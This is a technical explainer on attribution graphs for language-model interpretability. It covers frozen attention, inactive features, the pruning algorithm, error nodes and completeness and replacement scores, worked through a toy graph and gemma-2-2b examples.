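|---|---|---|---|
| E (token) | 3 | – | – |
| F1 (feature) | – | 3 | −2 |
| F2 (feature) | – | – | 6 |
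| X (error) | – | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of inputs | 3 | 4 | 6 |

F1 receives 3 from the token, so its activation is 3. F2 receives 3 from F1 and 1 from the error node, so its activation is 4. The logit receives 6 from F2, −2 from F1 and 2 from the error node, for a total of 6. No edges point to E or X, because the token is given and the error vector is a recorded constant with no explanation inside the graph.

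A single edge can be misleading about a feature's overall effect. F1's direct effect on the logit is −2, but F1 also supplies 3 of F2's 4 units of activation, and each unit of F2 adds 1.5 to the logit. This indirect effect is 4.5, so F1 raises the logit by 2.5 overall.

Because of the thresholds, this arithmetic does not always predict the result of an experiment. Setting F1 to zero would lower F2's pre-activation to 1. If F2's threshold is 0.5, F2 stays active and the logit falls by 2.5, to 3.5, as calculated. If the threshold is 2, F2 switches off and the logit falls to 2, even though the edges are the same.

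### Node limits, memory and run time

Computing the full graph takes one backward pass for every logit and every active feature. Ameisen and colleagues note that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. Memory is a tighter constraint, because the library stores the edges in a matrix with a row and a column for every node. A 100-token prompt in Gemma would have around 102,000 active features, so at four bytes per entry, its matrix would take more than 40 gigabytes.

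The library therefore limits the graph to 7,500 feature nodes by default. To select them, it first computes the edges into the logits. It then estimates each feature's influence, meaning its share of all direct and indirect paths to the output, and computes the edges into the most influential features first. It updates these estimates periodically as it computes more edges. In the toy graph, F2 would come first because of its edge of 6. The library would find F1's indirect route to the logit only after computing the edges into F2.

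At Gemma's average sparsity, an eight-token prompt already exceeds the default limit of 7,500 features. For the eleven-token Dallas prompt, this limit would leave out roughly a third of the active features. Hanna and Ameisen consider the omitted features unlikely to be important, which is plausible given the order in which the library processes features. But the sums in the graph are then incomplete, because they lack the omitted features' contributions to the other features.

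The backward passes can run in batches. In a packaged version of the library by Hanna and colleagues, the default batch size is 256, so 7,500 features need about 30 batches. Hanna and Ameisen report run times from seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion one, with transcoders ten times as wide as Gemma Scope's. Gemma-2-2b is near the small end of that range. Users with less memory can reduce the batch size or move parts of the model to the CPU or to disk, but this is slower. For larger models, Hanna and colleagues recommend up to 40 GB of graphics memory.

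### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing attention means that a graph can't show why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which this limitation matters little, but they also found many prompts where it makes the graph "essentially useless".

One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Language models do this with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the token "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" and to the logit. These edges are correct, but they show only that the model produced "Sally" because the word was in the prompt. They leave out the more interesting step, in which the heads attend to "Sally" because it came after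 "Aunt". That step happens entirely in the QK circuit. Older methods could explain it, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that the graphs might be a regression here.

In a multiple-choice question, the missing step is harder to guess. Researchers asked Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for the answer "B" led back to the letter B in the prompt and to a feature for tokens following "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers then found three features that fire on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. The graph can't show their influence on the output because they act by directing attention.

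Frozen attention can also make a word look irrelevant when it isn't. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, "National" has very little influence on the answer, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly steers attention. Similarly, if a word has little influence in a Gemma graph, that is only weak evidence that the model ignored it.

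Freezing the normalisation factors also hides a way that models may suppress signals, though this has received less attention. The residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues discuss the conjecture that models use this growth to discard information. A layer can write new signals at a larger scale, which raises the divisor and makes an old signal fainter without erasing it. Because the divisor is fixed, the graph has no edge for this kind of suppression.

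### Bringing attention back in

The most direct remedy is to trace the attention scores themselves. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that a score depends on two vectors, one at the query position and one at the key position, and is linear in each. If both vectors are sums of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

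$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j \; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $i$ runs over the features at the query position, $j$ over those at the key position, $v$ is a feature's vector, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Sorting the pairs by size shows which combinations contributed most to the head's attention. These pairwise contributions are called QK attributions.

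One also needs to know which heads to look at. Kamath and colleagues compute the share of each edge that each head carried, but this isn't practical between distant transcoder features, because the number of paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each edge passes through at most one head in sequence. With this method, edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, and that linearity was the main reason for using transcoders. They also tried two alternatives that put features on the attention layers instead, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer and error nodes came to dominate the graphs.

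The method recovered the missing mechanism in Haiku on the Aunt Sally prompt. An early group of heads copies "Aunt" information onto the token "Sally", because features for a first name at the query position match features for a title before a name at the key position. Later heads attend from the second "Aunt" to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of the heads involved, about 3 to 10% of all heads, the model stopped copying and predicted generic aunts' names.

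For the World War II question, the heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features. A test that suppressed those features on option B and added them to A or C supported this mechanism. How the model computes the "correct answer" features is only partly clear, because error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

A third example shows why it matters which head carries an edge. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" when the colour in the question is red. In the first case, features on "banana" feed a feature for plausible properties. In the second, fairly similar features on "banana" feed one for discordant statements. The source features alone don't explain the difference, but the two edges run through different groups of heads, one attending when the colour and fruit match and the other when they don't. Kamath and colleagues changed the answer from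 "Yes" to "No" by replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries only. An ordinary attribution graph sums over heads, so it doesn't show which heads carry each edge.

QK attributions don't fully explain an attention pattern. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to one token partly because the others scored low, and the method can't automatically identify which low scores are important. Many models, including Gemma, also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which complicates the formula.

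Neuronpedia began offering graphs with attention in April 2026. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the method, which comes from the research group OpenMOSS and adds sparse attention features, called LORSA, to the MLP transcoders. These features appear as triangles in the graph. Selecting one lists the query and key features, alone and in pairs, that contributed most to where it attends. Lin and colleagues launched this for Qwen3-1.7B, with an example graph of the Dallas prompt, but not for gemma-2-2b. The standard Gemma graphs still treat attention patterns as given.

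### Features that stayed off

The other major omission is features that are inactive on the prompt. Suppose another feature in the toy model, G, receives 2 from E and −3 from F1. Its pre-activation is −1, so it is inactive and has no node. If G would have strongly lowered the logit when active, F1 helped the answer by keeping G off, but the graph shows neither G nor the −3 edge from F1.

Ameisen and colleagues point to a real case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off and the model answers. Explaining why it answers, or why it makes something up about a less familiar name, requires knowing what turned those features off, which a graph of only active features can't show.

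If researchers already suspect that a particular inactive feature matters, they can add it to the graph as a node. Finding such a feature without a prior suspicion is harder, because about 425,000 of the roughly 426,000 features in Gemma's transcoders are inactive at any one token. Nearly all of these are inactive because they have nothing to do with the text.

Researchers can narrow the search by comparing pairs of contrasting prompts. Ameisen and colleagues compared questions about Michael Jordan with questions about "Michael Batkin", an invented name, and examined the features that were active on at least one prompt of a pair. This makes it easy to spot a "can't answer" feature that fires for Batkin but not for Jordan. They expect this strategy to be central to many analyses. However, it requires a good guess about what to contrast, and part of the appeal of attribution graphs is that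 users can explore them without a hypothesis.

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest a more automatic search, switching off active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active. This would find G, since removing F1 raises G's pre-activation from −1 to 2. It would miss a feature that either of two active features can keep off by itself.

Using a logit difference as the target helps explain why the model preferred one answer to another, but it only compares the effects of active features. In the joint post, Lindsey and colleagues list identifying important suppressive edges as an open problem for attribution graphs.

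## How a graph is pruned

The Dallas prompt has only eleven tokens, but its full graph has about 7,800 nodes, even with circuit-tracer's default limit of 7,500 features. A node can have an edge to any feature in a later layer, at the same token or a later one, which allows roughly 14 million edges, too many for anyone to read. Most of the important routes from the prompt to the output usually lie in a small part of the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues designed a pruning algorithm to find that part. It removes the nodes with the least influence on the output, and then the least important edges among the remaining nodes.

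### Scoring the nodes

A node's importance score has to include its indirect paths to the logit, because its direct edge alone is a poor measure of importance. In the toy graph from the last section, the token node E has no direct edge to the logit L, yet all of F1's activation comes from E.

The algorithm first replaces every edge with its absolute value. It then divides each edge by the total of all edges into the same target, so that every node's inputs sum to 1. For example, L receives 6 from F2, −2 from F1 and 2 from the error node X. The absolute values total 10, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The result is a matrix $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source:

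| Target | From E | From F1 | From F2 | From X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| F2 | – | 0.75 | – | 0.25 |
| L | – | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The path from E through F1 and F2 to L has a strength of 1 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. Adding up all the powers gives the indirect influence matrix:

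$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only lead to later layers. In a gemma-2-2b graph, the longest possible path has 27 edges: it starts at a token, passes through one feature in each of the 26 layers and ends at a logit.

A node's influence is its entry in the logit's row of $B$. If the graph has several logits, the algorithm weights each row by that token's probability $p_\ell$:

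$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell \, B_{\ell,s}$$

On the variant of the Dallas prompt where "Austin" has a probability of 44.1% and "not" has 7.7%, a path to "Austin" counts almost six times as much as an equally strong path to "not". Features that only support unlikely continuations therefore tend to disappear from the graph. (The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues provide multiplies $B$ by the weights from the wrong side, which would give every node a score of zero. Their main text describes the weighted average of rows used here.)

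The toy graph has one logit, so its weight doesn't affect the ranking and can be set to 1:

| Node | Strength of all paths to L | Influence | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| E | 1 × 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| F2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| X | 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The influences add up to 2.25, not 1, because a path counts once for every node it passes through. If several near-duplicate features in per-layer transcoders pass the same signal from layer to layer, the signal counts toward the influence of each one. A chain like the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph can therefore make up a large share of the total.

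### Where the cut falls

The algorithm sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until their cumulative share reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default. In the toy graph, F1 and E together reach 0.58, and F2 crosses the threshold by bringing the total to 0.84.

Published descriptions differ on whether that node, F2, is kept. The pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues keeps only nodes whose cumulative share is at or below the threshold, so it removes F2. According to its documentation, the circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches the threshold, which includes F2.

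The difference is serious in a graph this small because, without F2, the only remaining route is from E to F1 and then along the edge of −2 to L. F1 would seem to lower the logit, although its overall effect is +2.5. In a real graph, the two rules differ by a single node out of hundreds, usually one with a tiny share of the influence.

Logit nodes must be exempt from either rule. They have no outgoing edges, so their influence is zero, and applying the rule to them would remove the nodes that the graph is meant to explain. The pseudocode ranks tokens, features and error nodes together. At a threshold of 0.8, it removes error node X from the toy graph, even though X directly supplies 2 of the logit's 6 units. A pruned graph with few error nodes can therefore make the explanation look more complete than it is.

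### Pruning the edges

Next, the algorithm normalises the inputs again, using only the nodes that survived, and recomputes their influence. An edge's score is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence:

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = A_{t,s} \times \text{influence}(t)$$

An edge scores highly if it supplies much of the input to an influential node. For this step, a logit node's influence is set to its probability, because otherwise every edge into a logit would score zero.

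With E, F1, F2 and L left in the toy graph, F1 now supplies all of F2's remaining input. L receives 6 from F2 and −2 from F1, or shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The scores are:

| Edge | Share × influence of target | Score | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| E to F1 | 1 × 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| F1 to F2 | 1 × 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| F2 to L | 0.75 × 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| F1 to L | 0.25 × 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

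At the default edge threshold of 0.98, all four edges stay. A threshold of 0.9 would remove the edge from F1 to L and leave a simple chain from E to L, hiding that F1 also suppresses the answer directly. When pruning edges, both the pseudocode and the library keep the edge that crosses the threshold.

Pruning also breaks the sums that held in the full graph. F2's activation is still 4, but the only edge left into it has a weight of 3, because pruning removed X's contribution of 1. If the visible inputs to a Gemma feature don't add up to its activation, pruning is one likely reason.

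### What the thresholds do in practice

Ameisen and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to interpret, and they describe the values as arbitrary. The circuit-tracer library uses the same thresholds as defaults, and Hanna and colleagues kept them in a version packaged in 2026. However, the code example in their paper on the library sets the edge threshold to 0.95, as does *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which also uses circuit-tracer. Two graphs of the same prompt can therefore have different edges because of this setting alone.

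With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically get about 10 times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges, though the figures depend on the length of the prompt. Most of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes. If edges were spread evenly, keeping one node in ten would keep about one edge in a hundred, and edge pruning would only need to reduce those by a factor of five. At these rates, the Dallas graph would shrink to about 780 nodes and 28,000 edges, still far too many to read in one go.

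Ameisen and colleagues also pruned the graph of one acronym prompt at four node thresholds. They measured the effect with the completeness score, the influence-weighted share of nodes' inputs that comes from tokens or features rather than error nodes. Pruned nodes count as errors here, so the score falls as the graph shrinks.

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
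| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cuts lose little completeness per node removed. Going from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. These figures come from a single prompt, but they suggest starting with a moderately pruned graph and pruning harder only if it is unreadable.

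Gemma's graphs are much larger at similar thresholds. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, denser gemma-2-2b graphs had about 585 features at a node threshold of 0.7, compared with 27 nodes in the acronym graph. The prompts were different, so the comparison is not controlled. One likely cause is that Gemma's transcoders have about 1,020 active features per token across all layers, whereas Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred for their cross-layer transcoders. Chains of near-duplicate features probably add to the difference.

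The same study lowered the threshold to 0.4 to reduce each graph to a few dozen features. This left 42 features on the Dallas prompt and between 40 and 80 on similar questions about capitals. Even after this heavy pruning, 99 of 100 graphs for two-step questions still had features for the intermediate step, the state or country that links the question to its answer. These questions are simple, though, and several features usually represent the linking concept. Pruning would more easily remove a mechanism that depends on one weak feature.

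The same threshold can also leave very different numbers of nodes in two graphs of similar size. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the 80% and 98% thresholds to an image-generating model with separate streams for image and text. Graphs explaining text features kept a median of 493 nodes, compared with 310 for image features, although the text graphs were smaller before pruning. In the image stream, a few features had most of the influence, so fewer were needed to reach 80%. A large pruned graph may therefore reflect influence spread over many features rather than more computation by the model.

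### Does influence predict real effects?

Influence is calculated from the graph, so it is useful for pruning only if it reflects a feature's effect on the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts. They switched off each feature in turn and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's output probabilities changed. They then compared how well the feature's activation, its direct edge to the logit, and its influence predicted the size of that change.

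Influence correlated most strongly with the measured effects, followed by the direct edge and then activation, so counting indirect paths is worth the extra computation. This supports ranking features by influence, but it doesn't show that every feature below the cut is unimportant. The experiment used cross-layer transcoders, so it is only indirect evidence for Gemma's per-layer graphs.

### The cost of absolute values

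Because the algorithm takes absolute values, an edge that suppresses the answer counts as much as an equally strong one that promotes it. For example, F1 lowers the logit by 2 directly and raises it by 4.5 through F2, but the algorithm adds both routes to F1's influence.

If the direct edge were −4.5 instead of −2, the two routes would cancel exactly and F1 would have no net effect on the logit. Its influence would still rise from 0.65 to 0.72, because the stronger direct edge would make up a larger share of L's input. A lot of signal passes through a high-influence node on its way to the output, but the node may not have helped to produce the answer, and removing it might not even change the logit.

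Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero before normalising. Influence would then measure only support for the output, but a feature whose effects were all negative would score zero and disappear from the graph, hiding a real part of the computation. In their graph for the sport that Michael Jordan plays, features related to basketball promote the "basketball" logit and suppress the "football" one. Setting negative edges to zero would keep these features because of their positive edges, but their suppression of "football" would no longer count towards their influence.

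Absolute values are safer for exploring a graph because they keep features with suppressive effects visible. Users then have to check the sign of each edge and follow indirect paths before deciding what a feature did.

### Pruning or sparser transcoders

Training transcoders with a stronger sparsity penalty also gives smaller graphs, but Lindsey and colleagues recommend leaving 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph needs. To get 20 features per token, for example, one would train a transcoder with an L0 of 100 to 200 and prune the extra features.

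They reached this estimate by training cross-layer transcoders of the same design on GPT-2 at different levels of sparsity, then pruning the graphs by different amounts. For each final graph size, they compared how much of the influence on the output still came from the prompt rather than from error nodes. Very sparse transcoders with no pruning and dense transcoders with heavy pruning both did worse than combinations in between.

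A fair comparison has to count whatever pruning removes against the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues remove a feature, they add its output to the error node at the same layer and token, before taking absolute values. If X were the error node for F1's layer and token, removing F1 would change X's edge to F2 from 1 to 4 and its edge to L from 2 to 0. All the influence on L would then come from the error node, so the graph would not count as explaining any of the answer from the prompt.

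One plausible reason pruning helps is that it can take the prompt into account. The sparsity penalty in training limits the number of active features on all text, regardless of which ones matter for a particular answer. Pruning can keep a weakly active feature that matters for the prompt and drop a strongly active one that doesn't.

For gemma-2-2b, a tenfold reduction in nodes would be at the upper end of the recommended range. The Dallas graph is far outside that range because it keeps 42 of the prompt's roughly 11,000 active features, a reduction of more than 250-fold. Yet the middle layers have little to prune. The default transcoders may thus be too dense in the early layers and too sparse in the middle ones, and no single pruning threshold can correct both. Users can configure circuit-tracer to use denser transcoders from Gemma Scope, but that would help only in the middle layers, because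 the default is already the sparsest version for every layer.

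## Error nodes and how much of the computation is unexplained

Error nodes leave a more serious gap than pruning does, because a reader could examine the pruned nodes in the full graph, but error nodes have no interpretation even there. The share of the answer that depends on error nodes is a basic measure of how much a graph leaves unexplained.

### What an error node contains

Each of the 286 error nodes in the Dallas graph represents one error vector, $y - \hat{y}$, the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. This vector can combine the effects of a concept that has no feature, a feature that stayed just below its threshold, and small inaccuracies in the active features.

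An error node has outgoing edges like any other source, but no incoming ones. A feature's pre-activation is a linear function of earlier nodes, so the algorithm can divide it among them. The error has no such formula. It does depend on the MLP's input, and would be different if the prompt mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, but the only way to calculate it is to run the full MLP and subtract the transcoder's prediction. That brings back the nonlinear computation the transcoder was supposed to replace, so the local replacement model stores each error as a constant.

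The local model matches Gemma exactly even where the transcoders have missed a concept. If the layer-12 transcoder has no feature for Texas, for example, an error vector still carries the Texas signal from that MLP, and its error node can have a strong edge to a "Texas" feature in layer 14. The graph then shows that something in layer 12 supported the later feature, but not what it was or which words of the prompt it came from.

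### Replacement and completeness

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both are based on influence, the measure also used for pruning.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. In a full graph, every path starts at a token node or an error node, because only these nodes have no inputs. In the toy graph from the earlier sections, token E has an influence of 0.65 and error node X has 0.35, so the replacement score is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.35) = 0.65.

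The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct inputs that comes from tokens or features rather than errors. Each node is weighted by its influence, and the logit L has a weight of 1.

| Node | Weight | Share of inputs not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 |
| F2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| L | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total | 2.25 | | 1.90 |

The completeness score is 1.90 / 2.25 = 0.84.

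The table leaves out E and X because they have no inputs to judge. A program that included them and treated them as fully explained would add their combined influence of 1 to both totals and get 2.90 / 3.25 = 0.89 for the same graph. Completeness scores from different programs are therefore comparable only if the programs treat these nodes the same way, though replacement scores don't have this problem.

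### Why completeness is higher

In the toy graph, X supplies a quarter of F2's input. The completeness score deducts that quarter once, at F2. It then counts the whole edge from F2 to L as explained, although part of the signal on that edge came from X. The replacement score traces each signal back to its source, so an error early in a path also lowers the explained share of later steps.

The two scores have an exact relation, which follows from their definitions. Let $w_t$ be a node's weight and $e_t$ the share of its inputs that comes from errors. Any path that starts at an error node enters the rest of the graph at exactly one node, so the total influence of errors is the sum of $w_t e_t$ over all nodes with inputs. With $R$ for replacement and $C$ for completeness, and the logit weights scaled to add up to 1,

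$$1 - R = \sum_t w_t e_t, \qquad 1 - C = \frac{\sum_t w_t e_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

The sum of the weights is also the average number of edges in a path to the output, counting stronger paths more. In the toy graph, this average is 2.25. The unexplained share measured by completeness therefore equals the unexplained share measured by replacement divided by the average path length, or 0.35 / 2.25 ≈ 0.16.

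Completeness therefore understates the influence of errors in graphs with long paths. If paths average four edges, a graph can have a completeness of 0.9 while 40% of the influence on the answer comes from errors. Graphs from per-layer transcoders (PLTs) tend to have long paths, so the replacement score is more informative than completeness for gemma-2-2b.

### Scores on Anthropic's 18-layer model

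Ameisen and colleagues published two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". One graph used per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and the other a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each with 10 million features in total.

| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |

Completeness is almost the same in the two graphs, but replacement is far higher with the CLT. Path length can account for this. The formula gives an average path length of about 2.9 edges for the PLT graph and about 2 for the CLT graph. In both graphs, a typical node gets about a fifth of its input from errors, but the longer PLT paths have more steps at which errors can enter.

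Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over a test set of 260 prompts, which makes the results less dependent on any one unusual prompt. Switching from PLTs to a CLT was the biggest methodological improvement. Adding features also helped a lot, with diminishing returns.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward CLTs, though. If the model really strengthens a concept in stages, a CLT graph gets a higher score partly by leaving out those stages. This may have happened in the Copenhagen example, where the PLT graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, while the CLT graph showed none of this.

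### Small reconstruction errors, large effects

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. Yet on the telephone prompt, 39% of the influence on the answer came from errors.

Part of the reason is that errors enter at every step. Another is that reconstruction error is usually squared, which makes errors seem smaller than their effect on later features. Suppose an MLP's output has only two numbers, (5, 2), and the transcoder predicts (4, 0). The error is (1, 2). Its squared length is 5, compared with 29 for the true output, so the squared error is 17%. But a later feature with the encoder vector (1, 1) receives 4 from the transcoder's feature and 3 from the error node, so 43% of its input is unexplained.

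The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, almost twice as high, even with 235 active features per token. Errors could therefore play a substantial part in the graphs behind the published Haiku case studies.

### GPT-2 and Llama

Two other groups measured these scores on small open models. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Their example GPT-2 graph for the opposite of "large" has a replacement score of 0.77.

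These figures are much better than the 0.61 from the 18-layer model, although the CLTs of Draye and colleagues leave 20 to 30% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained. The results don't show that their CLTs are better, because the models have different numbers of layers, the prompts differ, and one of the figures is for a single prompt. A replacement score is most useful for comparing transcoders on the same model and prompts.

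Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs outperformed PLTs on both Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-2. Lower reconstruction error generally went with a higher replacement score, but this relation depended on the architecture. Skip transcoders had lower replacement scores than ordinary transcoders with the same reconstruction error, because everything the extra linear path contributes improves reconstruction, but only the part that comes from earlier features counts as explained in the replacement score. On Llama, skip transcoders still had some advantage over plain PLTs, though less than CLTs had.

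*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives another example of better graph quality without lower reconstruction error. It compares sparse autoencoder designs on 300 conversations. The design with the best completeness and replacement scores had a slightly higher reconstruction error than a standard autoencoder, 0.167 against 0.162.

### What is known about gemma-2-2b

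There seem to be no published replacement or completeness scores for full gemma-2-2b graphs built from per-layer transcoders, although the matrix of edges that circuit-tracer returns is enough to calculate both. For now, the evidence on how much of the computation these graphs leave unexplained is indirect.

The closest figures are for parts of graphs. Neuronpedia showcases a subgraph for the Dallas prompt in which people selected 21 features and sorted them into five groups. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) gives the subgraph's completeness as 0.70 and its replacement score as 0.30. The paper doesn't name the transcoders behind the subgraph, but they were probably per-layer, because Anthropic based its released Gemma graphs on Gemma Scope.

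These scores treat every feature outside the selection as an error. A replacement score of 0.30 therefore means that 70% of the influence on the output either starts at an error node or passes through a feature that the annotators left out. The full graph almost certainly scores higher than 0.30, but without that score, nobody can say how much of the 70% is due to error nodes and how much to omitted features.

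Birardi and Paulo also built a subgraph automatically from a graph with 1,182 features of the 2.5-million-feature CLT. Their method sorted 458 of these features into eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. These scores don't show that the CLT explains Gemma better than the PLTs do, because the automatic subgraph has more than twenty times as many features as the manual one.

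The sparsity of Gemma's transcoders suggests where their errors may be largest. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. One CLT, with exactly ten active features in every layer, left about 5 to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. When they let training distribute the same total number of active features freely across layers, most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 each and the last layer received fewer than one.

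The default Gemma Scope transcoders have nearly the opposite pattern, with the fewest active features in layers 11 to 22. If Gemma's middle layers are also the hardest to reconstruct, they will have large errors and few features to reduce those errors. Four of the six "Texas" features in the Dallas graph are in those layers. The comparison with Qwen3-8B is limited because Qwen3-8B is a larger model and because a CLT's early features can help reconstruct later layers, which PLT features can't do.

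### A test on an edited Gemma

A useful score should fall when the transcoders are known to be wrong. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) created such a case by editing single facts in gemma-2-2b's weights, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They then built graphs of the edited model with the 426,000-feature CLT, which Hanna and Piotrowski had trained on the original model.

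The edit changes the output of some MLPs, but the transcoder still predicts the old output. If $y'$ is the edited MLP's output for an input that hasn't changed, the new error is

$$y' - \hat{y} = (y' - y) + (y - \hat{y}).$$

The whole effect of the edit at that point goes into the error node, on top of the original error.

Across 20 edits, the median replacement score on the edited prompts fell by about 0.3, and completeness by about 0.06. The scores also fell on paraphrases of the edited fact, but barely changed on prompts about other subjects with the same relation and the original answer, such as other places in Paris. The replacement score thus fell substantially only where the problem existed. The fivefold difference between the two drops is about what the formula gives when paths average four or five edges, so the smaller fall in completeness doesn't mean that the damage was minor.

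The score after the Eiffel Tower edit was 0.49, near the bottom of the range for edited prompts. Scores typically fell by 0.3, so most of the graphs probably scored around 0.8 or higher before editing. This estimate is the best available indication of how well a CLT does on full gemma-2-2b graphs for simple facts. PLT graphs would probably score lower, based on results from the other models.

Friedman and Song tried to repair the CLT by training it further on the edited model's activations, using general wiki text, but the replacement score didn't recover. One plausible reason is that such text rarely involves the edited fact, so the CLT had few examples to learn it from.

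Running the same prompts through the base model and gemma-2-2b-it and comparing their replacement scores would take little compute and would help show where the base transcoders no longer fit the instruction-tuned model.

### When errors hide the mechanism

Error nodes sometimes cover the part of the computation a researcher wants to see. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an Office macro that finds and steals passwords, with the key words misspelled and randomly capitalised ("pASWORdS"). Haiku refused. Its graph has refusal-related features just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how Haiku recognised the request as harmful.

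Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the prompt is very different from typical text and a transcoder is likely to predict the model's activity badly there. It is still a problem for safety research, because disguised requests are among the cases where an explanation would be most valuable. Gemma's transcoders could also predict badly on text in other languages, because the Gemma Scope training text was mostly English.

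The problem also occurs on more usual prompts. Lindsey and colleagues, drawing on several groups' work with small models, report that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important circuits.

A graph with a good average score can still have this problem, because the average doesn't show where the errors are. In one graph with a replacement score of 0.7, errors might supply a modest share of every feature's input, leaving the main route from prompt to answer visible. In another graph with the same score, most features might get little input from errors, while the feature that identifies the state gets nearly all of its input from an error node. Before relying on a step in a Gemma graph, a reader should check how much of that feature's input comes from errors.

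### What the scores don't count

Both scores count a path as explained if it runs through features, even if nobody can tell what those features represent, so a replacement score of 0.8 doesn't mean that people understand 80% of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues consider their feature labels another major source of error, because the labels are usually much too coarse to predict exactly when a feature will be active.

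Neither score accounts for the frozen attention patterns or the graph's size. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* points out that using every MLP neuron as a feature would leave no error and give a replacement score of 1.0. For gemma-2-2b, this would mean almost 240,000 neurons per prompt token. Scores are therefore meaningful only alongside the number of active features. In that paper's tests on Gemma 3 4B, with 10 to 100 active features, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than an equal number of the most active neurons, but TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, did not.

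The scores also depend on absolute values, so errors that largely cancel out can make a graph look worse than it is. In the toy graph, X adds 2 to the logit. If X were instead two error nodes, one adding 5 and the other subtracting 3, and everything else stayed the same, the logit would still be 6. But errors would make up 8 of the 16 units of absolute input, and the replacement score would fall from 0.65 to 0.41. Opposing features can have the reverse effect and make a graph look better than it is.

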